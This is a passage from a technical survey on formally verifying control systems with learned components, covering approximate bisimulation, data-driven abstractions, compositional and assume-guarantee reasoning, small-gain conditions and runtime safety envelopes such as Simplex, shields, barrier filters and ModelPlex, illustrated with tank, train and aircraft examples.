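The bound from a bisimulation function means that runs with similar starting states and inputs stay close together. Girard notes that this is closely related to incremental input-to-state stability, which control engineers had already studied. Ordinary stability means that a plant settles at a resting state, while incremental stability means that any two runs converge under the same inputs. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that the two kinds of stability coincide for linear plants.

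This property excludes many ordinary plants. In the tank without a drain, two levels that start a metre apart stay a metre apart if water flows in and out at the same rates. Two cars that receive the same commands but start at different positions do not converge either. The property also excludes a ball that can settle in either of two dips, because two balls released on opposite sides of the ridge end up far apart no matter how close together they start.

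The hybrid conditions are weaker because they only require V_l not to increase. An error in the robot's position never shrinks, but it does not grow either, because the robot's low-level controller and the model receive the same velocity command.

For plants in which errors grow, one option is to let the precision vary. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) considers a number that starts at 1 or more and doubles at every step. No grid model stays within a fixed precision of this system, because every rounding error doubles too. But if the permitted error is a third of the model's value, the points 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and so on are enough, each standing for the numbers within a third of it. Variable precision can also reduce the number of states. For numbers between 1 and 16, the paper's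 target precision was 0.5 at the low end and about 3 near the top. The variable-precision model needed 8 states, whereas a uniform precision of 0.5 would need 32.

The other option is to give up the second direction, which safety does not need. Samari and colleagues distinguish complete abstractions, for which a suitable controller exists if and only if one exists for the plant, from sound ones, which match the plant in one direction only. The standard construction of a complete abstraction needs incremental stability, but a sound one needs only a growth bound, a limit on how far nearby states can drift apart in one step. The model then lists every cell the plant might reach within that limit, which gives a feedback refinement relation. The ten-state model of the tank is sound, although the tank is not incrementally stable.

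In *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026) keep both directions of the bisimulation for plants with random noise. Their method still assumes a form of incremental stability. It bounds the expected error, so the error in a single run can exceed that bound.

### Models and functions learned from data

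Finding V or a good grid is difficult even when engineers know the plant's equations, and they often do not. Researchers have used machine learning for both problems, but the guarantees differ.

When the plant's equations are known, a solver can check a learned model against them. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) trains a network to imitate the equations at sample points. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas containing arithmetic, then searches the whole region for a state where the network's error exceeds a chosen bound. If it finds one, that state is added to the samples and training resumes. If it proves there is none, the network plus a disturbance of that size includes every run of the plant within the region. This combined model can be rewritten as a hybrid automaton with simpler motion in each mode. Coppola and colleagues use the same kind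 of loop to find approximate bisimulations, with up to 50% fewer states than standard grids. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (2025) applies it to a form of exact bisimulation, where the search may never succeed because the system may have no finite bisimulation of that form. In all three cases the guarantee is a proof about the equations, so it does not depend on how well the training went.

When engineers can only run the plant and record what happens, they need a way to draw conclusions about states they have not sampled. Samari and colleagues group the available guarantees by whether they rely on statistics, Lipschitz constants, or known structure.

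A statistical guarantee comes from independent random samples. If a candidate function has ten unknown coefficients and engineers accept that its conditions may fail on up to 1% of states, about 6,600 samples make the chance of exceeding that 1% less than one in ten billion. But no finite number of samples reduces the 1% to zero, and the states where the conditions fail may be the dangerous ones. The 1% also applies only to the distribution the engineers sampled from, and a learned controller could steer the plant into those states far more often.

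A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, so it can extend a result from sample points to the gaps between them. Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025), in *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems*, train a network that in effect serves as a bisimulation function. Let η now be the worst value of its conditions over all the samples, where a negative value means that they hold with a margin. If every state lies within ε of a sample and L is the relevant Lipschitz constant, then η + Lε ≤ 0 proves that the conditions hold everywhere. For an electric motor with two variables, η was −0.01, L about 1.5 and ε 0.004, so η + Lε was about −0.004.

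This is a proof only if L is correct, and L depends on the Lipschitz constants of the unknown plant, which Basu and colleagues estimate from samples. In their other example, the estimate was 1, but the plant has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its equation contains √x, with x between 0 and 0.5, and the slope of √x grows without limit as x approaches 0. The theorem therefore does not apply to that example.

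Other methods have the same weak point. In *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations* (2024), Nadali, Zhong and colleagues learn an approximate simulation between two systems and an interface that converts one system's commands into the other's. They assume that the Lipschitz constants are known and suggest sampling when they are not. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) uses estimated constants to bound the difference between a mathematical model and a simulator. The bound does not cover differences between the simulator and the physical plant.

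Covering the gaps between samples is also expensive. With 100 sample points per variable, two variables need 10,000 samples and six need a trillion.

Known structure can sharply reduce the amount of data needed. If a plant is linear and the measurements contain no noise, one sufficiently varied run determines its behaviour completely, and the resulting guarantee is deterministic. Samari and colleagues also describe a 2025 method that builds a finite model of a plant with polynomial equations from only two runs, also with a deterministic guarantee. They list doing the same from noisy data for general nonlinear plants with disturbances as an open problem. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) handles nonlinear models and more general forms of uncertainty, but its guarantee for unseen data is probabilistic.

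## Composition: from proofs about parts to a proof about the whole

Suppose a plant has ten tanks joined by pipes, and each tank has a ten-state model. Together the models have ten billion combinations of states, too many to check comfortably, and a real plant may have far more parts. Engineers would therefore like to simplify and check each part separately, then draw a conclusion about the whole plant. Whether they can depends on how the parts interact.

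### Replacing one part at a time

P ∥ Q denotes the parts P and Q running together, and P ≼ A means that the model A simulates P. Simulation is compositional if P ≼ A implies P ∥ Q ≼ A ∥ Q for all P, A and Q. An equivalence with this property, such as a suitable form of bisimulation, is called a congruence.

If simulation is compositional, engineers can replace the parts of a plant one after another. From P₁ ≼ A₁ and P₂ ≼ A₂ it follows that

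P₁ ∥ P₂ ≼ A₁ ∥ P₂ ≼ A₁ ∥ A₂,

so if the two models are safe together, the two real parts are too. The property has to hold for every Q because the engineer who simplifies a tank may not know what it will be connected to.

Frehse (2004), in *Compositional verification of hybrid systems with discrete interaction using simulation relations*, showed that simulation is compositional for hybrid systems that share no variables and so interact only at discrete events. To see why, pair each state (p, q) of P ∥ Q with every state (a, q) in which a is a partner of p. The combined system can move in three ways:

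- One part makes a move of its own. If it is P, the model A can match the move, and if it is Q, nothing needs matching.
- Both parts take part in a shared event, such as "close valve". A can match P's half of the event, because the event is the label on the move, and Q does what it did before.
- Time passes for both parts. A can match P's time step with one of the same duration. Since P and Q share no variables, the path that A follows in the meantime makes no difference to Q.

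The tank and its controller can interact this way. Once a minute, the sensor sends the controller an event such as "level in the 5–6 band", and the controller replies with "open" or "close". Between events, neither affects the other. Two tanks joined by a pipe are different, because the level in each affects the flow into the other at every moment.

### Why shared variables break the argument

Suppose a pump delivers a steady 1 litre a second, and x is the total volume delivered. An engineer models the pump as one that runs at either 0 or 2 litres a second and can switch between these rates at any time. (The model's path has corners where the rate switches. Henzinger requires smooth curves, but many definitions of hybrid automata allow corners.) Over any duration of d seconds, the real pump delivers d litres, and the model can deliver the same amount by running at 2 litres a second for half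 the time. The model therefore simulates the pump.

Suppose the pump is now connected to a pipe that carries at most 1.5 litres a second and ends in a 100-litre vessel. Both the pump and the pipe restrict how x can change. The pipe can carry the real pump's 1 litre a second, so the vessel overflows after 100 seconds. The model pump can only run at 0, because 2 litres a second exceeds the pipe's limit. The vessel in the model therefore stays empty, and a safety check on the model passes although the real vessel overflows.

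The error arises because a time step in a transition system records only the endpoints and duration of a path. That is enough to prove a single system safe, but two parts that share a variable must follow the same path for that variable, and the labels don't show whether they can. The simulation relation paired the pump's steady path with the model's stop-and-go path because they had the same endpoints.

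### Over-approximating the interaction

In their 2004 work on the tank, Frehse, Han and Krogh over-approximated the continuous interaction. They used hybrid I/O automata, in which each shared variable is an output of one part and an input to others.

The pump shows why over-approximation can help. We can combine the transition systems of the two parts instead of the parts themselves, and allow a joint time step whenever the two steps have the same duration and agree on x at both ends. The model pump can then deliver 100 litres in 100 seconds in combination with the pipe, even though no single path suits both, and the check finds the overflow. The combination includes everything the real parts can do together, because any path they share also has matching endpoints. It is also compositional, because it uses only information that simulation preserves.

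For some parts this adds no false behaviour. Suppose the rates in each part can take any value in a fixed range, as they do in each mode of the tank. If each part has some path between the same two values of the shared variable in the same time, then both can also follow a straight line between those values. The model pump would have caused no trouble if the engineer had allowed it every rate from 0 to 2 litres a second, not just the two extremes.

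In other plants the over-approximation can be expensive, especially when the parts form a feedback loop. Take two draining tanks, with pumps arranged so that a high level in tank 2 speeds up the filling of tank 1, while a high level in tank 1 slows down the filling of tank 2. Let y₁ and y₂ be the distances of the two levels above their resting values, in metres, with

dy₁/dt = −2y₁ + 3y₂ and dy₂/dt = −2y₂ − 3y₁.

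The derivative of y₁² + y₂² is −4(y₁² + y₂²), because the terms 6y₁y₂ and −6y₁y₂ cancel, so both levels settle down.

Suppose the analysis of each tank keeps only a range for the other tank's level. If y₂ stays within 0.1 metres of zero, y₁ may be up to 0.15 metres from zero, because 3 × 0.1/2 = 0.15. Then y₂ may be up to 0.225 metres from zero. Each pass through both tanks multiplies the range by 2.25, so after five passes it is almost 6 metres. The ranges omit the timing of the two levels, so the analysis misses the cancellation that makes the real plant settle.

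### Keeping the whole path

Another remedy is to put the whole path in the label. *HpC* (Xu, Talpin and colleagues, 2025) does this in a process calculus, a formal language for building large systems from small processes. HpC extends the π-calculus, in which processes can send each other the channels they use to communicate. In the main example, a train gives a section of track the channels for reading the train's position and speed and setting its acceleration. When the train moves on, that section passes the channels to the next section.

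The label on a continuous step in HpC contains the path of every visible variable and the set of channels on which the process is ready to communicate. Two processes can let time pass together only if their paths agree on the variables they share. If both are ready to communicate on the same channel, they must do so before time passes.

Xu and colleagues prove that strong (exact) bisimulation is a congruence in this calculus. If P and Q are strongly bisimilar, then so are P ∥ R and Q ∥ R for every process R, and the same holds for the other ways of building processes. No path of the stop-and-go model matches the pump's steady path, so the two are not strongly bisimilar and the false proof of safety could not arise.

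This protection requires an exact match, so even a slightly different path breaks the relation. Xu and colleagues also define an approximate bisimulation, with one tolerance for values and another for durations, but their congruence theorem covers only the strong version.

They use the approximate version to compare an ideal train with one whose acceleration varies by up to 0.1 m/s² because of wind, slope and other disturbances. Over a 10-kilometre journey through two sections of track, the trains stay less than 400 metres apart. The proof puts the ideal and disturbed systems into a single hybrid automaton and finds an invariant that guarantees this bound, rather than combining separate results about the train and the track.

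In a second scenario, the train is refused entry to the next section, and the ideal train stops exactly at the boundary, 5 kilometres from the start. The precision there is 300 metres, so this result alone does not prove that the real train stays out of the next section. For that proof, the ideal train would have to stop at least 300 metres before the boundary.

### Assumptions about the neighbours

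A part often meets its specification only if its neighbours behave well. The tank avoids overflowing only if the controller closes the valve in time. Assume-guarantee reasoning makes such a dependence explicit. Let S be the specification for the whole system, and A an assumption about P₂, written as a simple model. The non-circular rule is:

- if P₁ ∥ A ≼ S
- and P₂ ≼ A
- then P₁ ∥ P₂ ≼ S.

The rule follows from compositionality. Since P₂ ≼ A, we have P₁ ∥ P₂ ≼ P₁ ∥ A, and S simulates P₁ ∥ A.

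In *Verification of Hybrid Dynamic Systems Using Linear Hybrid Automata*, Rajhans applies this rule to a thermostat and a furnace. The room must stay between 20 and 40 degrees. The thermostat reads the temperature every 5 time units and signals for heat to start at 25 degrees or below and stop at 35 or above. The thermostat cannot meet the specification alone, because the furnace controls when the heat starts and stops and, unless we assume otherwise, might never respond.

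The proof assumes that the furnace responds within 2 time units. The room warms by at most 0.7 degrees per unit. If one reading is just below 35 degrees, the heat stays on for 5 more units until the next reading and up to 2 more until the furnace responds, so the temperature reaches at most 35 + 7 × 0.7 = 39.9 degrees. A delay of 3 units would allow 40.6 degrees and violate the specification.

The furnace's heat exchanger has several temperature sensors, and the furnace may start blowing warm air only when all of them read 50 degrees. Each reading starts at 30 degrees and rises by at least 10 degrees per time unit, so they all reach 50 within 2 time units, as the assumption requires. The proof about the room can therefore ignore the sensors and use only this limit on the delay.

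Splitting the check saved a lot of time. With two sensors, a direct check of the whole system took 121 seconds, while the two separate checks took 2.8 seconds in total. With three sensors, the direct check had not finished after a day, and the separate checks took 24 seconds. But the advantage depended on the algorithm. When Rajhans used a faster method that considers only states reachable from the initial conditions, the direct check with four sensors took 24 seconds and the separate checks took 96.

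Someone also has to find an assumption strong enough to prove the specification but weak enough for the real part to satisfy. Rajhans notes that this takes considerable effort and intuition. For discrete systems, computer scientists have partly automated the search by starting with a coarse abstraction of a part and refining it when a check fails. Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues adapt this approach to hybrid systems in *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement Meets Hybrid Systems*.

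### When each part relies on the other

In a closed loop, the plant often needs an assumption about the controller, and the controller needs one about the plant. Frehse, Han and Krogh gave their tank and its controller separate specifications. For the tank with one valve, the two could be:

- S₁, for the tank: every reading is between 5 and 7 metres.
- S₂, for the controller: it issues "open" for readings below 6 metres and "close" otherwise.

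Suppose the controller is a lookup table that has entries only for readings from 5 to 7 metres and may issue anything outside that range. The controller satisfies S₂ only if the tank satisfies S₁, and the tank satisfies S₁ only if the controller satisfies S₂. The circular rule allows this:

- if P₁ ∥ S₂ ≼ S₁
- and S₁ ∥ P₂ ≼ S₂
- then P₁ ∥ P₂ ≼ S₁ ∥ S₂.

The rule is not valid in general, but the conclusion is correct here. The level starts at 6 metres, so the first command is correct. That command keeps the next reading in range, which makes the next command correct, and so on.

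Suppose a faulty controller sometimes issues "open" at 9.9 metres. Let S₁ now be the specification that the tank never takes part in an "open" event in the top band, and S₂ the specification that the controller never does. The first check runs the real tank with S₂, which never issues "open" in the top band, so the tank satisfies S₁. The second check runs the faulty controller with S₁, which blocks "open" in the top band. The event requires both sides to take part, so it never happens, and the controller satisfies S₂. Both checks pass, but when the real tank runs with the faulty controller, it accepts "open" at 9.9 metres and overflows.

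The second check went wrong because S₁ blocked an output of the controller, which no real tank can do. A non-blocking condition rules this out by requiring each specification to accept every output the other part might produce and to let time pass. S₁ would then have to accept "open" at 9.9 metres, and the second check would expose the faulty controller. Without the requirement to let time pass, a specification such as "the level is at most 10 metres" could hold by stopping time when the level reaches 10 metres.

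The circular rule is sound under this condition if the parts take turns, as the tank and controller do. Suppose the two real parts together violated a specification, and consider the first move that did so. One part made that move, and the other had kept to its own specification until then. The check on the part that moved therefore applies, and it rules out the violation.

This argument works only if one part violates its specification first, and there may be no first violation when parts react to each other instantly. For example, two amplifiers might each copy the other's output without delay. Each amplifier then meets the specification that its output is zero if the other does, but both outputs could also be 5 volts. If each amplifier instead halves its input, each output must equal a quarter of itself after one trip round the loop, so both outputs must be zero. The signal has to shrink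 as it goes round the loop, which control engineers call a small-gain condition.

### Girard's composition theorem

The same requirement makes it possible to combine bisimulation functions, which bound how far apart two runs of a system can be. Girard considers two systems, each driven by the other's state and by an external input:

dx₁/dt = f₁(x₁, x₂, w₁) and dx₂/dt = f₂(x₂, x₁, w₂).

Each system has its own bisimulation function Vᵢ, with decay rate λᵢ and input weight γᵢ. We compare two runs of the whole, and mark the states and inputs of the other run with a prime. For system 1, the state of system 2 is an input. The difference in that input is at most V₂, so

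dV₁/dt ≤ −λ₁V₁ + γ₁V₂ + γ₁‖w₁ − w₁′‖,

and the same holds with 1 and 2 exchanged. Now let V = α₁V₁ + α₂V₂, for two positive weights. Adding the inequalities gives

dV/dt ≤ −(α₁λ₁ − α₂γ₂)V₁ − (α₂λ₂ − α₁γ₁)V₂ + α₁γ₁‖w₁ − w₁′‖ + α₂γ₂‖w₂ − w₂′‖.

Apart from the external inputs, V decays if both brackets are positive, which means that α₁/α₂ lies between γ₂/λ₁ and λ₂/γ₁. There is room between those two numbers exactly when

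γ₁γ₂/(λ₁λ₂) < 1.

This is Girard's small-gain condition. If it holds, engineers can scale the weights so that both are at least 1, so V is never less than the distance between the runs. V is then a bisimulation function for the whole system. Its decay rate λ is the smaller of λ₁ − (α₂/α₁)γ₂ and λ₂ − (α₁/α₂)γ₁, and its input weight γ is α₁γ₁ + α₂γ₂.

For example, take two copies of the draining tank dx/dt = −2x + u, and let each inflow u be the other tank's level plus an external inflow. Each tank has λ = 2 and an input weight of 1, since a difference in the other tank's level enters the inequality unchanged. (Girard measures both inputs together as one vector, which would give γ = √2, but his proof needs only the inequality for dV₁/dt above.) The small-gain ratio is 1 × 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25. Weighting both tanks' functions by 1 gives a joint function with λ = 2 − 1 = 1 and γ = 1 + 1 = 2.

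Differences in starting level therefore shrink half as fast in the coupled tanks as in a single tank. The coupled tanks are also more sensitive to differences in external inflow. If the inflows in two runs differ by at most 0.4 metres a minute, each level can eventually differ by 0.4 metres, compared with 0.2 for a single tank.

Now suppose that each tank receives three times the other's level. The input weights become 3, the ratio is 9/4 = 2.25, and the theorem gives no joint function. None exists for these tanks, because differences between runs grow. If both levels start 1 centimetre higher in one run than in another, each difference e follows de/dt = −2e + 3e = e, so it grows exponentially and reaches about 1.5 metres after five minutes.

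The weights matter when the coupling is uneven. Suppose the level of tank 2 enters tank 1's equation with coefficient 1, and the level of tank 1 enters tank 2's equation with coefficient 3. The ratio is 3/4, so the condition holds, but the plain sum V₁ + V₂ does not always decay, because a difference in tank 1 can increase V₂ faster than V₁ decays. Under Girard's rule, with α₂ = 1, α₁ must lie between 1.5 and 2. Choosing α₁ = 1.75 gives a joint decay rate of 0.25, close to the best rate of about 0.27.

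The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The two tanks whose influences cancelled also have a ratio of 2.25, the same factor by which the range analysis grew on each trip round the loop, yet their runs converge. The ratio does not reflect the cancellation because an input weight measures the size of an influence but not its sign. Engineers can avoid the problem by treating the two tanks as one part. The distance between two runs of the pair shrinks at a rate of 2, so the distance itself serves as the bisimulation function.

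### Many parts and smaller models

Girard's theorem combines two systems, and its bisimulation functions compare a system with itself. *Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems* (Rungger and Zamani, 2015) allows any number of parts and compares each with a different model, usually one with fewer variables. The paper uses simulation functions, which work in one direction. For every command to the model, the plant must have a command that makes the function decay, apart from two contributions. One comes from the difference between the signals the plant and the model receive from their neighbours, and the other from the size of the model's command. The second disappears if the plant can reproduce the effect of the model's command exactly.

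When all these relationships are linear, the small-gain condition requires a matrix to have a spectral radius below 1. The matrix's entry in row i and column j is the influence of part j on part i, divided by the decay rate of part j. A spectral radius below 1 means that errors die away as they pass repeatedly through the network. If the condition holds, the maximum of the parts' functions, each suitably scaled, is a simulation function for the whole.

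If the tanks form a chain in which each feeds only the next, there is no loop and the condition always holds. If they form a ring, with decay rate 2 and coupling 1, the spectral radius is 1/2 however many tanks there are. If three such tanks each feed both of the others, the spectral radius is exactly 1 and the condition fails. It should fail, because an equal difference in all three levels never shrinks: in each tank, the drain reduces the difference exactly as fast as inflow from the other two increases it.

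Rungger and Zamani also describe the condition as requiring the gain around every loop to be below one. In the three-tank example, every loop has a gain of at most 1/4. Checking each loop separately is enough if only the strongest influence on each part counts, but not if the influences add up, as flows of water do.

In their example, Rungger and Zamani replace four connected linear systems with smaller models. They design a controller for the combined model to meet a specification in linear temporal logic, a language for requirements about the order of events. They report that they could not have computed the controller without the reduction.

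Both theorems cover only continuous motion. They allow a valve that switches between two inflows, because the inflow is an input, but not a jump that changes a variable, such as a reset that doubles it. A controller that switches the valve also cannot be one of the parts. Under the written rule, levels just below and just above 6 metres produce opposite commands, so no finite γ bounds the controller's response. For a learned controller, nobody may know where such thresholds lie. Engineers can instead compose only the parts of the plant and treat the commands as external inputs. Then, as with a single tank, commands that the plant and its model share add nothing to the error, whatever controller issues them.

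## The safety envelope: fixed rules around an unknown controller

If the commands are external inputs, the composed model allows dangerous ones, so the safety envelope has to block them. An envelope consists of a map from each plant state to the set of commands permitted there, and a fallback that picks one from that set whenever the learned controller issues a command outside it.

### What an envelope has to satisfy

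An envelope keeps the plant safe if engineers can find a set C of states such that:

- every initial state is in C, and every state in C is safe
- every state in C has at least one permitted command
- from any state in C, every permitted command keeps the plant safe until the next command is due and leaves it in C at that moment, whatever the disturbance

The proof is by induction. Suppose the plant is in C when a command is due. By the second condition, the envelope has a permitted command to issue. By the third, the plant stays safe until the next command is due, and is then in C again. Since the plant starts in C, it stays safe indefinitely. The proof holds however the learned controller chooses its commands.

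A set of plant states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some command keeps the plant in the set whatever the disturbance. This property depends only on the plant, whereas an ordinary invariant is defined for a closed loop with a particular controller. The union of controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, so every plant has a largest safe controlled invariant set, though it may be empty. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls an envelope perfect, or least restrictive, if it overrides a command exactly when that command might take the plant out of this largest set.

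### The tank's envelope

For the tank, C can be the whole safe range from 2 to 10 metres. The envelope closes the valve if the level is above 9.5 metres, opens it if the level is below 2.5 metres, and otherwise passes on the network's command.

| Level when the command is due | Command | Level a minute later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.5 m | open (forced) | 2.2 to 3.0 m |
| 2.5 to 9.5 m | open or close | 2.0 to 10.0 m |
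| 9.5 to 10 m | close (forced) | 9.0 to 9.8 m |

Every row ends between 2 and 10 metres, and the level moves in only one direction during each minute, so it stays in that range throughout the minute. A level that starts in the range therefore stays there under any controller, even one that issues random commands, is retrained every night or has been taken over by an attacker.

This envelope is also the least restrictive one. Above 9.5 metres, a minute of the fastest inflow would overflow the tank, so no safe envelope could permit "open" there. The table from the ten-state model was stricter, because the model cannot tell 9.1 metres from 9.9. (A real envelope also needs margins for sensor error, delay and errors in the model.)

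### Why checking the present state is not enough

If the envelope intervened only when the level was already unsafe, it would let the controller's "open" command through at 9.9 metres, and a minute later the level could be 10.4. Checking one minute ahead is enough for the tank, but not for a plant with momentum, such as the car that was going too fast to stop.

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, use the example of a train that must not pass a point e on the track. The train is at position p with speed v. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and its controller chooses between them at least once every T seconds. The largest controlled invariant set consists of the states in which the train can still stop in time:

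e − p > v²/2B.

Braking is always permitted. Accelerating is permitted only if

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

The first two terms on the right are the distance the train covers while accelerating for T seconds, and the last is its braking distance from the higher speed.

At 20 metres a second, with A = 0.5, B = 1 and T = 1, the braking distance is 200 metres, and the train may accelerate only if it has more than about 230 metres left before e. Between 200 and 230 metres, the envelope forces it to brake. With 150 metres left, the train will pass e at 10 metres a second even if it brakes at once. A check of only the present state and the next one would not detect this, because the train has not yet passed e and cannot reach it within the next second.

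### Simplex: a second controller as the fallback

Existing envelopes differ mainly in what engineers must trust. In the Simplex architecture, the fallback is a complete second controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them controls the plant. C is a set of states from which the safe controller can recover, and the monitor must switch to that controller before the plant leaves C. Engineers must therefore trust the safe controller, the monitor and the model from which they calculated C.

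The safety envelope also depends on the computer that runs it. If the network's software crashes or lets in an attacker, the monitor could fail too. Nesti and colleagues therefore ran the network and the safety-critical functions in separate virtual machines on the same chip, isolated by a hypervisor, a program that lets several operating systems share a computer. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a rover. For the pendulum, they calculated a region from which the safe controller is certain to bring the pole back upright. The rover's hazards are harder to put into equations, so they set limits on quantities such as its speed and its distance from obstacles. Such limits have the form of an envelope, but they guarantee safety only once someone has shown that they meet the three conditions.

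*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives the monitor's rule automatically. A barrier certificate is a function h of the state that is negative in the unsafe states and non-negative elsewhere. Under the safe controller, h may fall only at a limited rate, and the limit shrinks to zero as h does, so h never becomes negative. Once every control period, the monitor predicts h one period ahead under the network's command and subtracts a bound on the prediction error. The safe controller takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the plant might leave the region where the error bound holds.

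In simulations of a microgrid (a small local power network), this design kept the voltage safe even when the researchers attacked the neural controller. However, the proof has a gap because it uses the rule's prediction of h at the end of the period as a bound for the whole period. As a result, h could briefly dip below zero and recover without the monitor switching.

### Shields: an envelope from a finite model

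A shield does not need a trusted second controller. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes how to compute one by solving a game between the controller and its environment. The standard method starts with all the safe states of a finite model and repeatedly removes any state in which every command might lead outside the remaining set, until there are none left to remove. The remaining states form the model's largest controlled invariant set, and the shield permits every command that is certain to keep the system inside it. A pre-shield offers the network only the permitted commands, while a post-shield replaces a forbidden command after the network has chosen it.

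The table for the ten-state tank is a shield, and engineers have to trust the finite model behind it. Kabra and colleagues object that numerically computed shields lose their formal guarantee because they divide a continuous plant into cells. This is true if the model comes only from sample points. If a feedback refinement relation connects the plant to the model, the guarantee holds, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

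### Barrier filters, and what happens when nothing is permitted

A barrier filter replaces the table with an inequality. It uses a function h that is non-negative in the safe states, and permits a command only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − c) · h(present state),

where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If h is non-negative now, it will be non-negative at the next step. When the network's command fails the test, the filter looks for the closest command that passes. Engineers have to trust that one always exists.

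The tank shows how this can go wrong. For the upper limit, let h = 10 − x, where x is the level. Opening the valve can reduce h by 0.5 in a minute, so the inequality permits "open" only if h is at least 0.5/c. With c = 0.5, the level must be at most 9 metres. By the same reasoning, the lower limit permits "close" only at 3 metres or above. If a cautious engineer chooses c = 0.1 instead, the filter permits "open" only at 5 metres or below and "close" only at 7 metres or above. Each barrier works on its own, but together they permit no command between 5 and 7 metres, in the middle of the tank.

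In this situation, some filters choose the command that violates the inequality least. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested such a filter on simulated delivery drones with corrupted satellite positioning. The drones followed fixed routes and had to stay 100 metres apart by slowing down, holding their speed or speeding up. The filter estimated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the corrupted data and overrode the network based on that estimate, but this made almost no difference to safety. When Zongo and Wei instead gave the estimate to the network and let it respond, near mid-air collisions fell by 90%.

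Zongo and Wei conclude that a network with learned safety behaviour does better if it keeps control of the drone. That may be true for hand-designed filters. But the barrier argument gives a guarantee only while a drone still has a permitted command, so the experiment is not evidence against envelopes that meet the three conditions.

### ModelPlex: checking the model as well as the controller

A shield or a barrier filter can keep approving commands after the plant has stopped behaving like its model. ModelPlex also checks whether the plant still matches the model. It starts from a proof, in a logic for hybrid systems, that every run of the model is safe. The controller in the model can itself be an envelope that can issue any permitted command. ModelPlex then converts the model into arithmetic tests on pairs of successive measured states and proves the conversion correct. *Slow Down, Move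 Over* (2023) explains that these tests are enough because, if the model allows the plant's latest transition, the safety proof also covers the resulting state.

For the tank, one test would compare the command with the level. Another would check that, after a minute with the valve open, the level had risen by 0.2 to 0.5 metres. A rise of 0.7 metres would mean the proof no longer applied to this tank. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) lists this second kind of test as a difference between ModelPlex and Simplex monitors. The fallback must also pass the command test. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) defines a fallback as any program whose every action satisfies the controller's monitor.

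The test on the model can detect a deviation only after it has happened, and the fallback's guarantee depends on the same model. Könighofer and colleagues describe one response, Justified Speculative Control, which restricts a learning controller to verified commands only while the plant behaves as the proof assumes. Once the plant deviates, the controller may try other commands.

### Black-Box Simplex

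Ordinary Simplex needs a verified safe controller, which is difficult to build for a nonlinear plant. In the Black-Box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues, neither controller has to be correct. Each step goes as follows:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The second controller extends it into a sequence of commands meant to bring the plant to safety.
3. A decision module uses a model of the plant to check whether the sequence is permanently safe. This means that the plant stays safe while it carries out the sequence and then repeats the last command forever, whatever the disturbance.
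4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the module keeps the old one.
5. The module issues the first command of the stored sequence and removes it, unless it is the only one left.

The safety theorem assumes that the module starts with a permanently safe command sequence and accepts only permanently safe ones. The plant then stays safe whatever the two controllers output. After the module issues the first command, the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from the plant's new state, and the module replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence. C is the set of states from which such a sequence exists. Nobody has to compute C, because the stored sequence proves that the current state is in it.

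A module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem. A second theorem, on transparency, therefore gives conditions under which the main controller's command always reaches the plant. Every command the main controller proposes must be able to begin a permanently safe sequence, the second controller must find such a sequence whenever one exists, and the module must accept every permanently safe sequence. Real controllers and checks will not always meet the last two conditions, so the module will sometimes override a safe command.

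Mehmood and colleagues first tested the design on simulated robots that start on a circle of radius 10 and must cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 apart. They weakened the controllers for the test. With seven robots, the second controller produced an unsafe sequence at step 11, and the stored commands brought the robots to safety. With twelve robots, the module used stored commands ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724. Checking a sequence for seven robots with sensor error or disturbances took about 2 milliseconds.

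In the F-16 simulations, the main controller flew each aircraft straight towards the far side of a circle. The second controller was a set of neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for encounters between two aircraft. The module required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The table lists the closest approach in each test.

| Aircraft | Original collision-avoidance system | Black-Box Simplex |
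|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft come closer together because it interfered less with their direct routes. With fifteen aircraft, the margin was only half a foot. That is enough in a simulation where the module predicts the flight with the same equations used to simulate it, but not for real aircraft.

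The design also requires a plant that can stay safe under a fixed sequence of commands. A robot can stop and an aircraft can circle indefinitely, but no fixed sequence keeps the tank safe permanently. Even if the exact starting level is known, uncertainty about the flow widens the range of possible levels by 0.3 metres a minute. After 27 minutes the range is 8.1 metres wide, which is more than the safe range of 8 metres. A rule that reads the level once a minute, however, keeps the tank safe forever.

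### How engineers find an envelope

Könighofer and colleagues point out that no algorithm can find the most permissive envelope for hybrid plants in general, so engineers usually settle for a smaller set C that they can calculate.

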